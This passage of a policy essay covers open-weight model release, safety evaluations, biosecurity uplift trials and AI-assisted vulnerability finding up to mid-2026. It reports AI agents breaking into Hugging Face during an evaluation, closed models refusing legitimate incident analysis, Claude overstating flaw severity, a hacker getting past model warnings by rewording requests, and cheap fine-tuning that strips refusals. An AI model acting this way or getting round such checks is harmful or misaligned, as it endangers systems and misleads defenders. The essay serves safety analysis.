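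Zuckerberg expected Llama to become the most advanced model in the industry the following year. It did not, and Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That July he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a big change in capabilities might make open release unsafe (Fortune, 2025). But Meta's business plans had changed too. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes how the company hired a new research team and began to favour models it could keep private and charge for.

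| Date | Model | Who could download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, then anyone after the leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a personal computer | Anyone, under a permissive licence |
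| October 2026 | Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable | Nobody outside Meta |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone who accepts a more restrictive licence |

Zuckerberg argued for openness again in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he called it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. He also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check that models met them. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

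Critics objected to Zuckerberg's essay for different reasons. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked how anyone could expect to control a superhuman system when AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but thought that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models.

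By late 2026 Meta was publishing strong models but keeping its best ones closed. According to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), in September the company had not decided whether to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks is probably based on the older version 1.2, has 816 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave the model extra safety training, and the model met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework.

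There is a good safety argument for treating Muse Wonder differently. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out a high chemical or biological risk from the larger version without its safeguards. Those safeguards include separate filters, which anyone with the weights could leave off. Keeping the model closed also lets Meta charge for it, so either safety or revenue could explain the decision.

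The licence for Muse Spark Open is harder to explain as a safety measure. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to use the model in their products, and products that use it must display "Built with Muse". Lambert points out that the conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether other developers may train on those outputs. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

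## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the biological-weapons question

In August 2025, OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before publishing them, it had to estimate how dangerous they would be once somebody removed their safeguards, the same problem Meta later had with Muse Wonder. To do this, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as harmful as they could make it and measured the result.

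### Training the model for harm

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a hypothetical attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, enough to retrain gpt-oss but not to build a similar model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version in biology, with a web browser and specially collected material, and another in hacking.

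OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below High.

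| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | About the same |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

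On the written questions, the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent, while the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. But the retrained model could not match experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after extra training on that skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four more tests. On average across these, the retrained model was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of R1.

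The hacking version barely improved, partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. It scored below o3 on the professional-level practice challenges, and neither model could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. Open models have become better at hacking since then.

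### From test scores to marginal risk

OpenAI argued that a model no better than o3 must also be below High. It also argued that gpt-oss would add little because other open models could already do nearly as much. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even an attacker with excellent training tools could not bring the model up to High.

The margin was thin, however. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods and pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests. The exception was finding mistakes in protocols, so o3's rating seemed to depend heavily on that test. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance, but did not share them. A few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution.

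METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six that METR considered urgent. This outside scrutiny was useful, but OpenAI limited it by considering only changes it could make in 14 business days and by requiring its approval before METR could publish the review. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, or consider what would happen if a richer organisation, such as a biotechnology start-up, retrained the model and published the result.

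OpenAI's comparisons with other models erred in both directions. The researchers did not train the Chinese models for harm, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. The comparison with o3 understated what gpt-oss could add. The public never had o3 without its refusals, and attackers had to trick the hosted version from accounts OpenAI could monitor. An open model only as capable as o3 would therefore still give attackers something new.

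Comparing each release with existing open models also lets small increases add up. If developers may publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best open one, ten releases could raise the score by 30 points. OpenAI's researchers recognised this problem and recommended judging absolute risk as well. A fixed ceiling would solve the problem, but outsiders cannot check whether a model is below the ceiling if the developer keeps it secret.

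### Why refusals do not survive fine-tuning

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It changes when the model will answer but leaves most of that knowledge in place. A little training in the opposite direction can bring the answers back, because the model doesn't have to relearn the subject.

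*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could defeat current defences. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which people who fine-tuned models for harmless purposes weakened the safeguards without noticing.

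In a 2026 pilot study, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point tested "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models modified to remove their refusals, and found almost no guardrails left. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also use open weights to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

The ten-example attack also worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Gomes goes too far in concluding that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental problem untouched, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the altered model, filter its answers and close the customer's account. The company may apply these safeguards badly, but nobody can impose them on a downloaded copy. The experiment is also too old to show how well current services resist such attacks.

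Gomes makes a better point about European regulation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Removing refusals takes so little computing power that it would fall below any likely threshold.

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators found that its dual-use abilities, those useful for both good and harm, were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also removed most of its remaining refusals cheaply, with little loss of ability. Refusals may still discourage a casual user, but a model's refusal rate at release is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could get from it.

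### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge that a model never had, so one defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models learned from the full collection, and others from a version from which the team had removed documents related to biological threats.

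The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents used in the last phase of training and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The team tested the models' knowledge with questions about relatively harmless facts related to biological threats. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a format in which the model could not compare the choices. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did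 not fall noticeably.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, whose protections usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts how a finished model processes dangerous topics.

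Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds, because the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would be cheap to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training material would be a bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. But only one group would have to pay for this, and it could then share the retrained model with everyone else.

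The filtered models still answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences, alone or together, stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. This weakness matters less for simple facts, because anyone who can find the right passage hardly needs the model. But a more capable model could read hundreds of papers, combine their findings and correct the user's mistakes.

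Removing only some of the material may achieve very little. When training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Its researchers found no clear difference in biology scores between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. *Deep Ignorance* provides better evidence that thorough filtering works, but the models it tested were small and weak, and a frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology.

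### Modules that developers can remove

Thorough filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. In July 2026 the research company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a way to keep that knowledge in a removable part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is called GRAM, short for Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules. The developer adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model is trained on virology text, it can use its general weights to make predictions, but the training mainly changes the virology module. Deleting that module removes most of what the model learned about virology.

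The team tested a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Turning the four modules on or off gives 16 versions from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. Deleting a module removed knowledge almost as well as filtering did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore through harmful fine-tuning. After the team used an unlearning method on a finished model, fine-tuning brought back nearly all the knowledge. When half the training data was left unlabelled, GRAM isolated sensitive knowledge better than filtering did. This could be an advantage, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

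GRAM could let a developer publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version only to approved laboratories. But the largest model in the experiments had only 5 billion weights, and the team measured how well the models predicted text, not how much they could help someone in practice. Deleting a module made a bigger difference in larger models, but they still predicted text on the deleted subject better than smaller models did. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in its products and may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to ordinary science to separate.

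### Novices in the laboratory

How much these defences matter depends on whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon. AI models do very well on written tests, although answering questions is much easier than making an experiment work. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

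Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Participants got safety training and a lesson in using AI, but no laboratory instructions. The main goal was to complete three tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

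Only 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Nine successes are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the study's five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent of the internet group. None of those differences was statistically significant. The AI group also usually got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped somewhat or not at all, but it probably didn't triple the chance of success. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

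This trial lends some support to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, because participants rarely finished even with unfiltered access to the best closed models of the same summer. It is much weaker evidence about later models.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a review by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, including recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Bad advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, had therefore held the novices back. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Better advice might have produced more successes, but finding out would require another laboratory trial.

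GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a co-author of the original trial, recommends running such a trial every six months. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. Unlike the participants, a real attacker might lack a fully equipped laboratory and have to work in secret, but might also have more than eight weeks and be much more determined.

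Trained biologists may be a bigger concern than novices, because they can recognise bad advice and carry out good advice. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from 2026, in a trial with 33 people who had doctoral-level training. Those who used the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and planning an attack is easier than carrying it out.

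### Whether biology favours attackers

In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter arguing that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He worried that capable models could soon help people turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defending against such a virus would take years, and he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines, as an example. He wanted tests before release to settle the question.

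During Operation Warp Speed, American regulators authorised the first covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, only 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. But manufacturing and distributing enough doses took much longer, and millions of people died in the meantime. AI may speed up vaccine design, but defenders still have to run clinical trials, build factories and persuade people to take the vaccine, while an attacker does not.

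The best sceptical reply is that practical work is a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge. Someone who gets good answers from an AI model still has to carry out difficult experiments, often for months, without being caught. Hong and colleagues found little sign that AI helped novices complete even a harmless version of that work. Governments can also make an attack harder without restricting AI, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

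SecureBio scientists doubt this obstacle is as large as it seems. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their judgment deserves weight because they and their co-authors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but it cannot replace a trial.

Automation could also make practical skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its materials and fix some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, so they do not prove that a novice could use such a laboratory to make something dangerous.

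The sceptics have the better evidence about the AI models of 2025, but it does not answer Amodei's main point, which is about who would gain more from open weights once AI can give substantial help. Amodei has the stronger argument on that question. Most of the people who would respond to a biological attack work for health agencies, drug companies and universities, and a developer can identify them and give them gated access. An attacker would gain much more than they would from weights that anyone can use in secret.

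Gating would still disadvantage laboratories in poorer countries. Gomes points out that many countries cannot train frontier models and would have to depend on foreign companies, which might refuse to serve them or later withdraw access. But most medical research does not require expert help with dangerous viruses, so an open model without that knowledge could meet many of these laboratories' needs if filtering or GRAM works on frontier models.

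## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders access first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview first. This head start might do lasting good, even if attackers get a similar model a year later. Drug companies need months to respond to a new virus, but a programmer can sometimes repair a software flaw in an afternoon. Once users install the repair, attackers can't use the flaw against them.

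### Why Anthropic kept the model back

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was extremely good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

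Anthropic attributed this skill to the model's general ability to write and reason about code. O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of training data, but doing the same for this skill would be hard because a model that couldn't understand code would be useless to programmers.

The alternative was to release the model as a hosted service with safeguards. But in a progress report that May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. A defender and a criminal may type identical requests when checking a program for flaws. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to selected organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing.

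### Who got access and who decided

Eleven organisations, all American, joined Anthropic as launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could.

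Anthropic chose the participants, though it was also discussing the model with American officials. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this kind of work.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Analytics Insight listed Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the reported participants.

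OpenAI chose a broader scheme. Its Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, let people who proved their identity with a photo of a government ID use OpenAI's models for security work with fewer refusals. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. In April it added higher levels of access, and people approved for the highest could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much shorter list.

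The difference was smaller than OpenAI's talk of democratising access suggested. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the best tools still required a separate application. A month later, OpenAI offered its next specialised model only in a limited preview (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

Checking identities gives access to many more small defenders than choosing important organisations does. It also gives access to more people who might lie about their intentions, although a criminal who has shown a passport is easier to ban and prosecute.

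### The argument for a head start

1. A new model finds serious flaws that people and older tools have missed.
2. Its developer gives it to defenders and keeps it from attackers.
3. Defenders fix the flaws, and users install the fixes.
4. Attackers later get a similar model, either from another company or as open weights, and find fewer flaws left to exploit.

The lasting benefit comes from the third step. Without it, delay only postpones attacks, which is useful, but much less so than preventing them.

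The argument for giving defenders access first works only if attackers do not steal the model, get in through a participant's account or already have something nearly as good. The head start must also last long enough for defenders to use it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

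Defenders also have to find the same flaws that attackers would. If a program has ten thousand flaws and each search finds a different hundred, fixing one hundred barely helps. And users have to install the fixes quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to work out where the flaw was. Anyone who doesn't install it may then be in more danger than before.

Above all, defenders have to fix flaws about as fast as the model finds them. A long list of unrepaired flaws protects nobody and would be very valuable to anyone who stole it.

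### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

Companies that owned their code did well at first. By late May, the roughly 50 initial partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could pay to use, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks through an Anthropic security product.

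Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some unannounced fixes. But it acknowledged that fixes were also slow, taking two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

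Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, the entry shows only a date and a digital fingerprint. Anthropic then adds the flaw's status and severity ratings, and later the details, which outsiders can compare with the fingerprint to check that they have not changed. In November the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and gave a harsh verdict in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger had 7,349 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 193 waiting to be reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

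VulnCheck pointed out that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. Anthropic's own dashboard shows more progress because it includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. It listed 629 fixes by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), up from the 421 that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded in September.

| Flaws found by Claude in open-source software | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
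|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers and not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

So maintainers probably fixed about 208 flaws in those eight weeks, not 15, but that is still slow. By the dashboard's figures, they had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. At 208 every eight weeks, they would need more than three years to clear the remaining reports, and by then attackers would surely have models at least as good as Mythos Preview. This estimate is rough and probably too pessimistic, because more than half of the outstanding reports had arrived since early September and some will turn out to be mistakes.

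VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which makes the project look worse than it was. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to maintainers, who were unlikely to fix flaws they didn't know about. The German site KIberblick noted in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. VulnCheck's review is therefore good evidence that volunteers were falling behind, but it can't show whether Glasswing as a whole was failing.

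One limitation of the dashboard favours Anthropic: it counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainer releases a repair, though Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it. The delay before installation is short for a web browser that updates itself, but may be years for a factory controller or an old home router.

### Reports that waste a maintainer's time

The main shortage was of people who could check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic began letting maintainers ask for scans and check the results themselves. By November it had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for them.

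This can move the work to someone with less time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program that an enormous number of devices use. Of the 34 reports from Anthropic that he had published, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and nine were still pending. According to the Atlantic Council, he said the rate of security reports to curl had doubled in a year, and Anthropic was only one of the senders.

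Claude also exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. A volunteer who can't trust Claude's ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

A slower process may get more repairs per report. KIberblick, which runs a small AI scanning project, claims that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings because it checks each one and includes evidence before reporting it. The site was promoting its own work, and 120 findings are easier to manage than 38,000. But the result fits Stenberg's experience and suggests that money for reviewers and repairs would have helped more than further scanning. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*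 (2026) announced a $35 million fund of Claude credits for securing open-source software. The credits can pay for Claude to write a repair, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust it.

### Whether cheaper models would find the same flaws

If models already on sale could find most of these flaws, attackers could find them too, and withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders little extra time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without giving the details.

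Some evidence supports this view. VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security firm AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Maintainers had also fixed at least 18 of the flaws in the ledger before hearing from Anthropic. The many duplicates may be further evidence that others were finding the same flaws, though Anthropic may have listed some flaws twice.

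None of this is a replication. To test Schneier's claim, someone would have to give a cheaper model a whole program, in the version Mythos examined, without hinting where the flaw was. Showing the model only the few lines that contain a known flaw would be a much easier test, because most of the difficulty is finding those lines among perhaps millions. The test would also have to count false alarms, since a model that called every function dangerous would catch every flaw.

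The evidence on the other side is stronger, though it doesn't come from a controlled test either. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but extra effort alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. That seems the most likely reading of the evidence.

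Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes the better objection that ordinary criminals don't need the most sophisticated flaws. He describes a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, after telling the models he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude raised nine policy warnings and GPT-5.2 raised one, and the hacker got past each one by rewording the request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. Uren wants governments to spend less effort on restricting models and more on securing computer systems.

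Both hacking tools in that case were closed models, so the case counts against hosted safeguards at least as much as against open weights. Uren is right that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos, but they need time to do so, and giving defenders access first is one way to provide it.

### The smaller defenders left out

Glasswing had about 200 participants after the June expansion. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

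Choosing the biggest suppliers first was still sensible. When Microsoft fixes Windows, every dentist who uses it benefits without applying for access. But Microsoft and the Linux Foundation can't fix the booking system that a local programmer wrote for the dentist, and many foreign governments and companies also have custom software. Some of the launch partners also sell security products, so early access gave them an advantage over rivals that had to wait. Anthropic may have chosen them only because they protect so many customers, but their advantage is the kind of commercial side effect that Yandle's theory predicts.

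From August, Anthropic tried to reach more defenders by giving them indirect access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Business customers could have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but could not ask it for anything else. This is a good way to share the benefits of a dangerous model, but it works only for tasks that Anthropic or its partners have planned for, and emergencies often involve unexpected ones.

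### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, had such an emergency in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, according to its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026. It first tried leading closed models through their developers' services. It had to submit real attack commands and exploits, and the services blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

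The first account did not name the closed models, but Hugging Face identified them in a longer report on 27 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the models treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

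The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days. The stolen passwords and other sensitive material in the logs never left the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he had a reason to stress this. But in its written account, the company said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

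The incident is strong evidence that safeguards can block defenders when they most need help. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to refuse security work that could be used for either attack or defence, so this was a predictable drawback of the policy. The incident is weaker evidence against withholding Mythos Preview, because Hugging Face needed a model that would read the logs, and one less capable than Mythos did so.

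### Whether wider approval would be enough

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access scheme after the break-in. Anthropic already had a similar scheme for some of its public models, but Hugging Face's responders either were not in it or found that it didn't cover their work. In October Anthropic expanded the scheme to include its Mythos models and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

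| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Attacking systems, with permission, to test them | Two weeks, often longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems such as power grids | The riskiest authorised tests | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

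The lowest tier covers the work that Hugging Face was trying to do, and an independent researcher can apply with an ordinary paid account, which answers much of the complaint about small defenders' access. The tier also gives them a stronger model than they could download and lets Anthropic watch for abuse.

Some of the complaint remains. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 9 to 13 July, so a company that applied for access on discovering such an attack might wait two days while the attack continued. Defenders therefore have to apply in advance, and those with no security staff are the least likely to do so. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals. It normally requires them to let it keep their data, though some customers are exempt, and it is planning a version that would let organisations store the data in systems they control.

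Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. A foreign hospital or bank has to worry about the American government too, which in June ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. By contrast, once a company has downloaded GLM-5.2, nobody can withdraw its copy.

Open weights therefore have an advantage in an emergency, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should have published the weights of Mythos Preview. Hugging Face managed with an open model that attackers could already download, so its example supports keeping models of that level available. Publishing Mythos Preview in April would have given attackers a stronger model while thousands of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. Many small organisations would have gained little from the weights because they lack the hardware and staff to run such a large model.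 Approved access through a security product they already use would probably help them more.

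## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can overrule a developer's decision about who may use a gated model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and was the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

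### Three days on sale

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked security work so broadly that they also caught many harmless requests.

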